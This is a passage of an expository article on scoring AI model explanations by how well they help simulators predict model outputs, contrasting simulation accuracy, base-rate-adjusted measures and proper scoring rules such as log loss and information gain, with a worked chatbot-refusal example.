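# Scoring Model Explanations by Information Gain Instead of Prediction Accuracy

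## Testing an explanation by predicting the model

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives its outputs. It may be a paragraph that a chatbot writes about its own answer, or a list of the words that made a spam filter more likely to label an email as spam. Explanations are hard to judge because, for most models, nobody has a record of the true reasons to compare them with. Researchers have therefore turned to an indirect test. If an explanation conveys how a model works, someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do.

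Studies that run this test usually score each explanation by the share of predictions that are correct. This share is easy to compute and understand, but other scores can rank the same explanations differently.

Suppose a bank uses a model, the *explained model*, to approve or reject loan applications. It rejects a woman's application, and an *explainer* gives the reason that her debts are too large for her income. The explainer can be the explained model itself, as when a chatbot justifies its own answer, or another model, or an algorithm that probes the explained model from outside. A *simulator*, which can be a person or another model, then reads the explanation and an input and predicts the explained model's output. The tester runs the explained model on that input and compares its output with the prediction. The simulator scores a point if the two match, even if the bank should have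 decided differently.

In *forward simulation*, the simulator predicts the model's output on the same input that the explanation is about. The simulator sees the woman's application and the remark about her debts, but not the decision, and predicts whether the model approved or rejected her. This is easy because the remark gives the output away, as many explanations do. In *counterfactual simulation*, the simulator predicts the output on a related input. The simulator knows that the model rejected the application and why it said it did, and predicts what the model would do if the same woman had paid off most of her debts. The explanation helps only if it carries over to this new case, which it does not describe.

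*Simulation accuracy* is the share of the explained model's outputs that the simulator predicts correctly. On its own it says little about the explanation, because a sensible person can guess many loan decisions without one. So testers measure accuracy twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and subtract:

$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

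If a simulator gets 70 of 100 altered applications right without the explanations and 78 right after reading them, the gain in accuracy is 0.08.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this formula on 18 large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. One of their tasks was to judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave a verdict and explained it, and five other LLMs then predicted its verdict on a second patient from the same records who differed in at most two features. If a model changes its verdict when only the patient's age changes, its explanation should have mentioned age. Over 7,000 such pairs, from seven datasets, explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. (The same researchers also divide the gain by the room left for improvement,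 which gives larger figures.)

### Where the test came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim named the two kinds of simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers mostly called a model interpretable because it looked interpretable to them, and they proposed several experiments with human subjects as a remedy. Their forward simulation is the one described above. In their counterfactual simulation, the subject sees an input, an output and an explanation, and has to say what must change in the input for the model to give some other output. Researchers still use this version. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for example, users edit one attribute of a case to try to flip the AI's prediction.

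Most later work follows *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which gave people the edited input and asked them only to predict the model's output, because this is easier to run on a large scale than asking for creative edits. Hase and Bansal also changed the forward test. Subjects first studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The explanations covered only the 16 studied examples, so they could not reveal the answers for the test inputs, and the change in accuracy between the two rounds measured their effect.

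Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 responses. One of the models being explained classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was right on half of them. A student who ignored the model and always gave the true label would therefore score 50%.

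Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods. Without explanations, the students predicted about 63% of outputs correctly on reviews and 71% on census records. Only one of the ten combinations of method and dataset brought a clear improvement. LIME, which approximates the model near one input by a simple weighted sum of features, added 11 points on the census records, give or take nine. When Hase and Bansal split the results by type of test instead, the only clear effect came from a method that shows the stored example most similar to the input, which added 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation and nothing in forward simulation. With intervals this wide, they could have missed smaller real gains.

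They also asked the students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict whether a student would get the next question right. On film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no relation. If that is right, asking people whether an explanation is good cannot replace testing their predictions.

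*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that LLMs write in ordinary prose. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In a real example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon, but it also said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

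An LLM wrote follow-up questions of this kind for each explanation, and human annotators decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes/no questions of general knowledge, the implied answer matched the model's actual answer about 80% of the time. The match rate was no higher for explanations that people found plausible (correlation about 0.01), although annotators agreed reasonably well on plausibility (0.39).

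The 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well the annotators would have predicted without an explanation, and random guessing on a yes/no question is right half the time. In one check, the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen. The match rate fell from 83% to 38%, so the content of an explanation clearly affects readers' predictions. To measure how much a normal explanation adds, they would need to compare it with no explanation.

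Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made that comparison with both people and LLMs as simulators, using the same set of general-knowledge questions, StrategyQA. In the human part, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer to it, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation in view. Each of the 50 starting questions had seven follow-ups, each written in a different way, such as adding a relevant fact to the question or swapping "all" for "some". For each prediction, the volunteers had to choose yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

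After people saw the explanations, their accuracy at predicting the model rose only slightly, from 0.614 to 0.634. That gain could well be due to chance, and some of it might come from seeing the same question a second time. The explanations raised their confidence in their predictions considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38.

The LLM simulators seemed to benefit far more, with a mean gain of about 0.30 for the weaker one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 0.15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. But these figures do not measure the same thing as the human ones, because an LLM simulator could reply that it was unable to guess, and Hong and Roth counted every such reply as a wrong prediction. Much of the apparent improvement came from the simulators guessing more often. In one typical condition, the weaker simulator guessed on 41% of questions without explanations and on 76% with them. Its accuracy over all questions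 rose from 0.338 to 0.645, while its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.844. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its expected accuracy would have risen from about 0.64 to 0.76, less than half the original gain.

The kind of explanation also matters, but more in some settings than in others. On StrategyQA, it made little difference whether a model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a large difference on questions about a passage of text, with an LLM as simulator. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly predicted answers by 18 to 24 points, while justifications after the fact raised it by 3 to 4.5. But Llama 3's reasoning also helped the simulator predict *other* models, by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for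 Llama 3 itself. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, and the rest from information about Llama 3.

LLM simulators are cheap, and most recent studies rely on them, but they can often do the task as well as the explained model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave LLM simulators only a description of a text-classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets the simulators still predicted more than 70% of the explained model's outputs. The model had got half of the test inputs wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator had to share at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations changed these predictions only slightly. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mainly solve the task themselves, although they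 do not claim that the explanations go unused. A small gain from an LLM simulator may therefore mean that the explanation was poor or that the simulator barely needed one, and the result may not carry over to people.

### Forecasts and bits

The volunteers in the StrategyQA study became much more confident, but simulation accuracy doesn't measure confidence. It scores a near-certain prediction the same way as a hunch. To capture the difference, the simulator can give a *probability forecast*, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely each output is. Instead of "the model will refuse", the forecast might be "0.7 that it refuses, 0.3 that it answers". A badly chosen score gives people a reason to exaggerate. Under a *proper scoring rule*, nobody can expect to score better by reporting anything other than their true belief.

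A forecast also lets us measure uncertainty, usually in *bits*. Learning the result of a fair coin toss, where heads and tails each have probability 1/2, gives one bit of information. Two tosses have four equally likely results, so learning both gives two bits. In general, an event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise when it happens, so rare events carry many bits and near-certain ones almost none.

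Now load the coin so that it lands heads nine times in ten. Heads is what everyone expects, and seeing it supplies only log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits. Tails supplies log₂(10), about 3.32 bits. Averaging the two by how often they occur gives

$$0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

This average surprise is the *entropy* of the coin. For any coin that lands tails with probability *p* the formula is

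$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Entropy is largest, at one bit, for a fair coin, and falls to zero for a coin with two heads, whose tosses give no information. For a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, it is about 0.08 bits. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains for a forecaster who knows only the coin's true probabilities. A forecaster with the wrong probabilities will be more surprised on average than one with the true probabilities.

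### A model that refuses one request in ten

If a chatbot refuses 10% of requests and answers the rest, a simulator who knows only this rate has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each response, the same as for a toss of the loaded coin above. An explanation can reduce this uncertainty by sorting the requests into groups in which refusals are more or less common.

Two explanations describe when the model refuses requests. According to explanation A, the model tends to refuse a broad kind of request. This kind makes up 20% of all requests, and the model refuses 45% of them and 1.25% of the others. According to explanation B, the model always refuses a narrow kind of request. This kind makes up only 2% of all requests, and the model still refuses about 8.2% of the others. The simulator knows these rates and can tell which requests each explanation covers. The counts for a thousand requests are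 as follows.

| | Requests picked out | Refusals among them | Other requests | Refusals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | none | none | 1,000 | 100 |
| Explanation A | 200 | 90 | 800 | 10 |
| Explanation B | 20 | 20 | 980 | 80 |

Explanation A covers 90 of the 100 refusals, but a simulator who predicts a refusal every time it applies will be wrong more often than right. A simulator who uses explanation B the same way will always be right when predicting a refusal, but explanation B doesn't cover 80 of the refusals.

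## What simulation accuracy rewards, and how base rates distort it

A simulator who knows only that the chatbot refuses one request in ten does best by always predicting an answer, which is right for 900 of the 1,000 requests. Explanation A changes none of these predictions. The chance of a refusal rises from 10% to 45% for the 200 requests it covers and falls to 1.25% for the other 800, so an answer is still more likely in both groups. Accuracy stays at 0.90, and the simulatability gain of A is zero. With explanation B, the simulator switches to predicting a refusal for 20 requests, all of which the chatbot refuses. Accuracy rises to 0.92, a gain of 0.02.

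A gets no credit under this score, although it traces 90 of the 100 refusals to a fifth of the requests, because accuracy changes only when the simulator's probability of a refusal crosses 50%. That probability can rise from 10% to 49% without affecting the score, but a rise from 49% to 51% reverses the prediction.

The same point can be put as a formula. Suppose an explanation sorts the requests into groups, where group *g* makes up a share *w* of all requests and the model refuses a share *r* of that group. As long as refusals are the rarer output overall,

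$$\text{gain} = \sum_{g:\; r_g > 1/2} w_g\,(2r_g - 1).$$

Only groups with a refusal rate above 50% add to the sum. B has one such group, which contributes 0.02 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.02. A has none, so its gain is zero, and even a much better version of A might have no gain. If A's 200 requests contained all 100 refusals, the simulator could rule out a refusal for the other 800. But the refusal rate among the 200 would be exactly 50%, so the gain would still be zero.

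### Cheap scores and hard-won gains

How hard it is to cross 50% depends on the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a refusal after the simulator learns that an explanation applies are

$$\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{P(\text{answer})}\times\frac{P(\text{applies}\mid\text{refusal})}{P(\text{applies}\mid\text{answer})}.$$

The odds of refusal start at 1 to 9. An explanation makes refusal the more likely outcome only if it applies more than nine times as often to refused requests as to answered ones. Explanation A applies to 90% of refused requests and 12.2% of answered ones, a ratio of about 7.4, which is too low. If the model refused half of all requests, any ratio above 1 would be enough, and an explanation with the same two percentages would raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.89. If the model refused one request in a hundred, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

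A lopsided base rate also makes a high score easy to get. In *The Dutch Draw*, Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) calculated the best expected score that a predictor can reach without using the inputs. For accuracy, this baseline is the share of the more common output. Across eight public datasets, it ranged from 0.541 for a set of heart patients to 0.883 for a bank's marketing records. A predictor could therefore reach an accuracy of 0.88 on the bank's records without using the inputs, though the same score on the heart data would be far above the baseline.

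Base rates can distort the gain too, because it depends on what the simulator knew beforehand. Someone with no idea how often the chatbot refuses might guess at random and score 0.50. An explanation consisting only of "I almost never refuse" would raise their score to 0.90, a gain twenty times that of B. A tester can prevent this by telling the simulator the base rate, or by showing some of the model's outputs before the first round of predictions, as Hase and Bansal did with their 16 examples.

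Real refusals can be far more lopsided than one in ten. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four LLMs whether they would refuse a request, then made the same request in a fresh conversation. Each model was therefore its own simulator and had no explanation to work from. Gondil had sorted the requests by how harmful they looked, and the models refused only 0.3% of the "borderline" requests but 57% of the "likely harmful" ones.

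Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its own behaviour correctly on 91.0% of the borderline requests and 79.3% of the likely harmful ones. If its refusal rates were close to those just given, always predicting "I will answer" would have been right on about 99.7% of the borderline requests, so the model's higher score was still worse than a fixed guess. On the likely harmful requests, the best fixed guess would have been right 57% of the time, 22 points below the model's score.

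Accuracy also depends on how readily a simulator predicts the rarer output. Gondil used *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory, to separate this readiness from a model's ability to tell its future refusals from its future answers. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher *d′* than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but lower accuracy (80.0% against 88.9%), because it predicted too many refusals. On requests that it answered at least four times in five, its predictions were right only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2.

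### Proper, but not strictly proper

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the common claim that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule, and gives an example. If 80% of emails are spam, a filter that gives every email an 80% chance of being spam will be 80% accurate. Another filter may give 95% to obvious spam and 30% to probable non-spam, and also be 80% accurate. Both have the same accuracy, although the second is far more informative.

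Accuracy rewards a simulator for naming the most likely output, but not for reporting honestly how likely that output is. Suppose accuracy turns a probability forecast into a prediction of whichever output the forecast makes more likely, then gives 1 point if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simulator who believes that the chance of a refusal is 45% expects 0.55 points from any forecast below 50% and 0.45 from any forecast above it. Reporting 45% therefore gives the highest expected score, but so does reporting 20% or 0%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) states that accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It is proper because no forecast has a higher expected score than the simulator's true belief, and not strictly proper because other forecasts can score equally well.

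Two very different simulators of the chatbot can therefore both score 0.90. One uses A to forecast a 45% chance of refusal for the requests A covers and 1.25% for the rest. The other forecasts 0% for every request. The first is *well calibrated* because the model refuses 45% of the requests that the simulator gives a 45% chance of refusal. The second gives a 0% chance of refusal to 100 requests that the model refuses.

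Dimitriadis and colleagues' data on solar flare forecasts contain such a case. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% on 27.3% of days, and Trinity College Dublin's on 27.5%, so the Korean forecasts score slightly higher on accuracy. But on at least one day the Korean forecasts gave zero probability to what then happened, which the Dublin forecasts never did.

### Repairs that keep right-or-wrong predictions

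Many researchers deal with skewed base rates by changing how they count correct predictions, without asking for probabilities. The usual methods start from two rates: the *true-positive rate* (TPR), which is the share of the model's refusals that the simulator predicted, and the *true-negative rate* (TNR), which is the share of the model's answers that the simulator predicted. If the simulator predicts a refusal whenever the explanation applies, A gives a TPR of 90/100 = 0.9 and a TNR of 790/900 ≈ 0.878, while B gives a TPR of 0.2 and a TNR of 1. Without an explanation, a simulator who always predicts an answer has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1.

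| Score | Formula | No explanation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.600 |
| Geometric mean | √(TPR × TNR) | 0 | 0.889 | 0.447 |
| Cohen's kappa | (Acc − *C*) / (1 − *C*) | 0 | 0.538 | 0.310 |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | correct predictions / all predictions | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.600 |

In the formula for kappa, Acc is ordinary accuracy and *C* is the accuracy expected if the simulator made the same number of refusal predictions but assigned them at random. A balanced test set contains as many refusals as answers. A scores well above B on all four measures, although B has the higher plain accuracy.

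*Balanced accuracy* reaches this result by weighting each error in inverse proportion to how common the true output is, as Ferrer (2022) shows in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. With one refusal in ten, missing a refusal counts nine times as much as wrongly predicting one, so B's 80 missed refusals outweigh A's 110 false alarms. The ratio of nine comes only from the base rate. If the chatbot refused one request in a hundred, the ratio would be 99, even if missing a refusal were no more serious than before. Plain accuracy weights both errors equally, which is also arbitrary. In the example from *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), it would count leaving a patient with syphilis untreated as no worse than treating a healthy one.

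Balanced accuracy also changes what a simulator should predict. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) notes that balanced accuracy is highest when the cutoff for predicting the rarer output is that output's base rate. The simulator should therefore predict a refusal whenever the chance of one exceeds 10%, so the table assumes that it predicts a refusal for every request that A covers. If the simulator is instead asked what the model will most likely do, and responds honestly, it will predict an answer for all of these requests. Its balanced accuracy with A is then 0.5, the same as without an explanation. The measured value of A can therefore range from 0 to 0.389 depending on the instructions, and the higher value comes from a simulator that predicts 110 too many refusals.

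Balanced accuracy also does not depend on how often a prediction of refusal is correct. Suppose the model refused one request in a thousand, and A still covered 90% of the refused requests and 12.2% of the answered ones. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.889, even though the model would refuse fewer than 1% of the requests A covered.

This weakness matters in the study of individual neurons, the small units inside a network, because many neurons are rarely active. An explanation of a neuron is a short description of the inputs that activate it, such as "pets". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures in two ways. In one test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that a good description covered, which made it too narrow. In the other, they added random inputs until it covered twice as many, which made it too broad. A useful measure should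 give the damaged description a lower score in both tests.

Balanced accuracy detected the narrowing for 99% of real neurons but the broadening for only 54%. Plain accuracy did badly on both, detecting the narrowing for 24% and the broadening for 70%. Balanced accuracy can miss broadening when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on one input in a thousand, and a perfect description of it is broadened to cover twice as many inputs. Half of the inputs it covers are now wrong, but these false alarms make up only about 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy drops by 0.0005, below the 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues required. Five measures passed both tests, including the ordinary correlation between the neuron's activity and the presence of the described concept. For the refusal example, this correlation is 0.58 with A and 0.43 with B.

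The *geometric mean* is stricter than balanced accuracy, because a simulator that fails completely on one output scores zero however well it does on the other. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, chose it for one of their training experiments because accuracy depends so strongly on how often each output occurs. For A, it hardly differs from balanced accuracy. For B, it can favor random guessing. A simulator that tosses a coin for every request has a TPR and a TNR of about 0.5, so its geometric mean is also about 0.5, which is higher than the 0.447 of a simulator that uses B and never raises a false alarm. The simulator using B could raise its score to about 0.56 by also predicting refusals for a random 37.5% of the remaining requests, even though these extra predictions contain no information.

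*Cohen's kappa* was originally a measure of agreement between two judges that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A simulator who uses A as in the table predicts 200 refusals and is right on 880 requests, an accuracy of 0.88. If the 200 predicted refusals were scattered at random, the expected accuracy would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.538. For B, the accuracy is 0.92 and the chance level is 0.884, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) ≈ 0.310. A has the higher kappa, even though using A this way is less accurate than always predicting an answer, which would be right 0.90 of the time.

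Kappa subtracts luck but still depends on the base rate. If A kept its TPR and TNR while refusals became as common as answers, its kappa would rise to 0.78. If refusals fell to one in a hundred, it would drop to 0.11. Balanced accuracy would be 0.889 in all three cases. Kappas from test sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) constructs cases with skewed classes where the worse of two classifiers, judged by the correlation between predictions and true classes, gets the higher kappa on the same test set. That doesn't happen with A and B, which both scores rank in the same order.

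A *balanced test set* changes the data but not the scoring method. The tester keeps the 100 refused requests and draws 100 of the 900 answered ones at random. On average, A then covers 90 refusals and about 12 answers, so a simulator who knows how the set was made can predict a refusal with 88% confidence. Plain accuracy is now 0.889 for A and 0.600 for B, and the simulator scores best by honestly predicting the most likely output. But the 88% figure holds only in the test. In ordinary use, the model refuses 45% of the requests A covers, so a simulator who learned about the model there would predict answers to them unless told about the balancing.

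Testers also differ in what they balance. Hase and Bansal balanced by whether the model was right, which stops a simulator from scoring well by always giving the true label, but not by always giving the model's most common output. To block both strategies, a tester would need equal numbers of all four combinations of the two outputs with right and wrong answers.

Balancing can also hide errors when the output is very rare. Researchers studying neurons often take half of the test inputs from those that activate the neuron most and the other half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that with this sampling, even correlation no longer reliably penalized overly broad descriptions, falling for only 60% of the neurons. If a description wrongly covers one inactive input in a thousand, 25 random inputs will almost never include one of these errors.

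None of these repairs takes the simulator's confidence into account.

### Rules that never read the explanation

A predictor can follow the rule "always predict an answer" without reading an explanation, and balanced accuracy reduces the rule's score to 0.5. But test sets can also contain regularities other than base rates that balanced accuracy doesn't correct for. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found some in the data used for *automated interpretability*, where LLMs both write and test explanations of a network's internal parts.

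*Features* are patterns of activity that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model. A feature is active on some *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and inactive on others. One LLM reads texts that activate the feature and describes what they have in common. In a test called *fuzzing*, a second LLM, the scorer, reads this description and an excerpt with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The correct answer is yes if the feature was active in the excerpt and no if it wasn't. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores the results of many such tests.

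Chen drew 500 features of GPT-2 small at random, with 1,001 stored test runs. A typical feature comes with 20 active excerpts and 5 inactive ones, so a scorer that always predicts "active" is right 80% of the time. On balanced accuracy, which corrects for this imbalance, the LLM scorers averaged 0.838. A rule that predicts "active" whenever the excerpt's middle token is marked reached 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software builds the excerpts. It cuts each active excerpt to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. It then marks the tokens with strong activity, so the ninth almost always gets a mark. Inactive excerpts have no activity to mark, so the software chooses positions with a random number generator that it resets to the same starting value each time. The marks therefore keep landing in the same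 places, hardly ever in the middle.

Inactive excerpts also have more marks, averaging 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active excerpts. The software sets the number of marks in inactive excerpts by counting all active tokens in the active excerpts, including weakly active ones that it leaves unmarked there. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the inferred starting value is wrong, the marks in the inactive excerpts were in other places, so Chen recalculated the result with those marks placed at random. The middle-token rule fell to 0.880, still above the scorers' average, but it won on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule is stronger evidence because its score of 0.969 doesn't depend on where the marks are.

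Other test sets had different shortcuts. In newer Neuronpedia runs on the model Gemma 2, the excerpts are longer and the peak can be anywhere. The middle-token rule was almost useless there, at 0.552. The counting rule reached 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the LLM scorers, though on only 27 runs. In a set that OpenAI released in 2023, the task is to predict how active a neuron is on each token, and the score is the correlation with its real activity. The files list the five most activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the explanations. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut.

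It is unclear whether the LLM scorers on Neuronpedia used theirs. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 excerpts where the middle-token rule gives the wrong verdict, and the scorers got most of them right. But their accuracy was somewhat higher for features on which the counting rule did well. Chen also found no sign that the position of the peak changes which features are rated well explained, though this comparison covered only 49 features and one scorer.

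Chen tested whether a scorer uses the explanation by also giving it shuffled explanations, which belonged to other features. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. When Jev judged whether an unmarked excerpt contained anything that would activate the feature, its balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504, about chance, with the shuffled ones. Chen then built new excerpts that began at random points, so that a token's position would not help predict the peak, and had Jev predict the activity of each token. The correlation with the real activity was 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. The best rule based on position alone reached 0.015.

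A scorer trained on data with a shortcut can learn to rely on the shortcut instead of the explanations. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. On features the model had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activity. A copy trained without any explanations reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. On the new excerpts, the correlation for the model with explanations fell to 0.193.

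Chen proposes reporting every score alongside the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items. A score would count as evidence about the explanation only if it beats that rule and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. Comparing against the rule detects test items that can be answered correctly without an explanation, while shuffling detects a scorer that doesn't use the explanation, for instance because it can solve the task alone, as Poché and colleagues suspect of their simulators.

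For the chatbot, the best such rule is to always predict an answer. Its accuracy is 0.90, which A equals and B beats. The comparison is only as good as the list of rules the tester thought to try, and a rule picked after looking at the data will seem stronger than it is. Chen also derived a way to remove the shortcuts in the marks, by copying the marks of randomly chosen active excerpts onto the inactive ones. Any rule that uses only the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, but Chen has not yet built such a test set. Until someone does, a fuzzing score of 0.838 is hard to interpret, because the LLM scorers may well have read the explanations carefully on items where counting the marks would have worked better.

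## Log loss and other proper scores

Plain accuracy and all its adjusted versions turn each forecast into a yes or a no before counting. To credit explanation A for raising the simulator's probability of a refusal from 10% to 45%, a score has to use the probability itself. The simplest such score, the *linear score*, rewards exaggeration because it gives the simulator as many points as the probability it assigned to what happened. A simulator that believes the chance of a refusal is 70% expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points from reporting 70%, but 0.70 points from reporting 100%.

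A proper scoring rule never does. Let *S*(*p*, *i*) be the points for reporting the probabilities *p* when output *i* occurs. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are *q* expects

$$S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i).$$

The rule is *proper* if *S*(*q*, *q*) ≥ *S*(*p*, *q*) for every belief *q* and every report *p*. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*. For a loss, where lower is better, the inequality is reversed. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, uses this loss convention.

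The definition comes from Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They trace the idea back at least to Good, who proposed the log score in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterized the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Savage made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971.

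### The log score and the Brier score

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and log loss is the same number with the sign reversed. The proof that it is strictly proper needs only the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. Subtract the expected score of the honest report from that of any other report:

$$\sum_i q_i\ln p_i-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\le\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)=\sum_i p_i-1\le 0.$$

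The sums run over the outputs that the forecaster thinks possible. The difference is zero only if *p* equals *q* for every output, so any other report has a lower expected score. The size of the shortfall is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which is what a forecaster loses on average by reporting *p* when the true probabilities are *q*.

The *Brier score*, which Brier proposed in 1950, uses squared errors. For a forecast *p* of a refusal, the loss is (1 − *p*)² if the model refuses and *p*² if it answers. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squares for both outputs, which doubles every figure.) If the true chance of a refusal is *q*, the expected loss is

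$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only for an honest report, so the Brier score is strictly proper too.

If scored by accuracy, a simulator who believed the chance of a refusal was 45% could report 45%, 20% or 0% and expect the same score. Both proper scores give the three reports different expected scores.

| Report | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss (bits) | Expected Brier loss |
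|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.248 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 1.222 | 0.310 |
| 0% | 0.55 | infinite | 0.450 |

The main difference between them, shown in the last row, is that the Brier loss of a single forecast can't exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. If a simulator gives a refusal a 1% chance and the model refuses, the log loss is 6.64 bits. If the forecast was 0.1%, the loss is 9.97 bits. The Brier losses are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, although the second forecast gave the refusal a tenth of the probability. If a simulator gives zero probability to something that then happens, its average log loss is infinite, however good its other forecasts were. The Korean solar flare forecasts have an infinite log loss for this reason, even though their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the Dublin forecasts.

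Such severity has some justification. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so assigning zero is a worse kind of mistake than an ordinary misjudgment. But one mislabelled test case, or one careless "0%", can then decide the result of a whole study.

Log loss and the Brier score also differ in how they treat models with more than two possible outputs. Suppose the bank's model can approve an application, reject it or pass it to a clerk, and it approves. One simulator forecast 60% approve, 40% reject and 0% clerk, and another forecast 60%, 20% and 20%. Both have a log loss of 0.74 bits, because log loss depends only on the probability given to the actual output. Their Brier losses, summed over the three outputs, are 0.32 and 0.24, so the second simulator scores better because it spread its remaining probability evenly. Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability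 of what happened should count, and proved for forecasts of continuous quantities that, under some regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that meets this requirement. Gneiting and Raftery call the argument debatable, since meteorologists often want to give credit for near misses.

### Scoring the two explanations

Without an explanation, the simulator forecasts a 10% chance of refusal for every request. Its average log loss is then 0.469 bits, the entropy of the chatbot's refusals. With explanation A, it forecasts 45% for the 200 requests that A covers and 1.25% for the other 800. With explanation B, it forecasts 100% for 20 requests and 8.2% for the other 980.

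| | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0.090 |
| Explanation A | 0.900 | 0.276 | 0.059 |
| Explanation B | 0.920 | 0.400 | 0.073 |

The *information gain*, which is the average fall in log loss, is 0.193 bits for A and 0.069 bits for B. The Brier loss falls by 0.031 with A and 0.017 with B. A therefore does much better than B on both proper scores, but worse on accuracy.

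Nearly all of B's gain comes from 20 requests. On each of them the simulator saves 3.32 bits, the surprise of a refusal that it expected only one time in ten. That makes 66 of the 69 bits that B saves over the thousand requests. A changes every forecast by a moderate amount, and some of the changes do harm:

| Requests | Number | Bits saved on each with A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered and refused | 90 | 2.17 | 195 |
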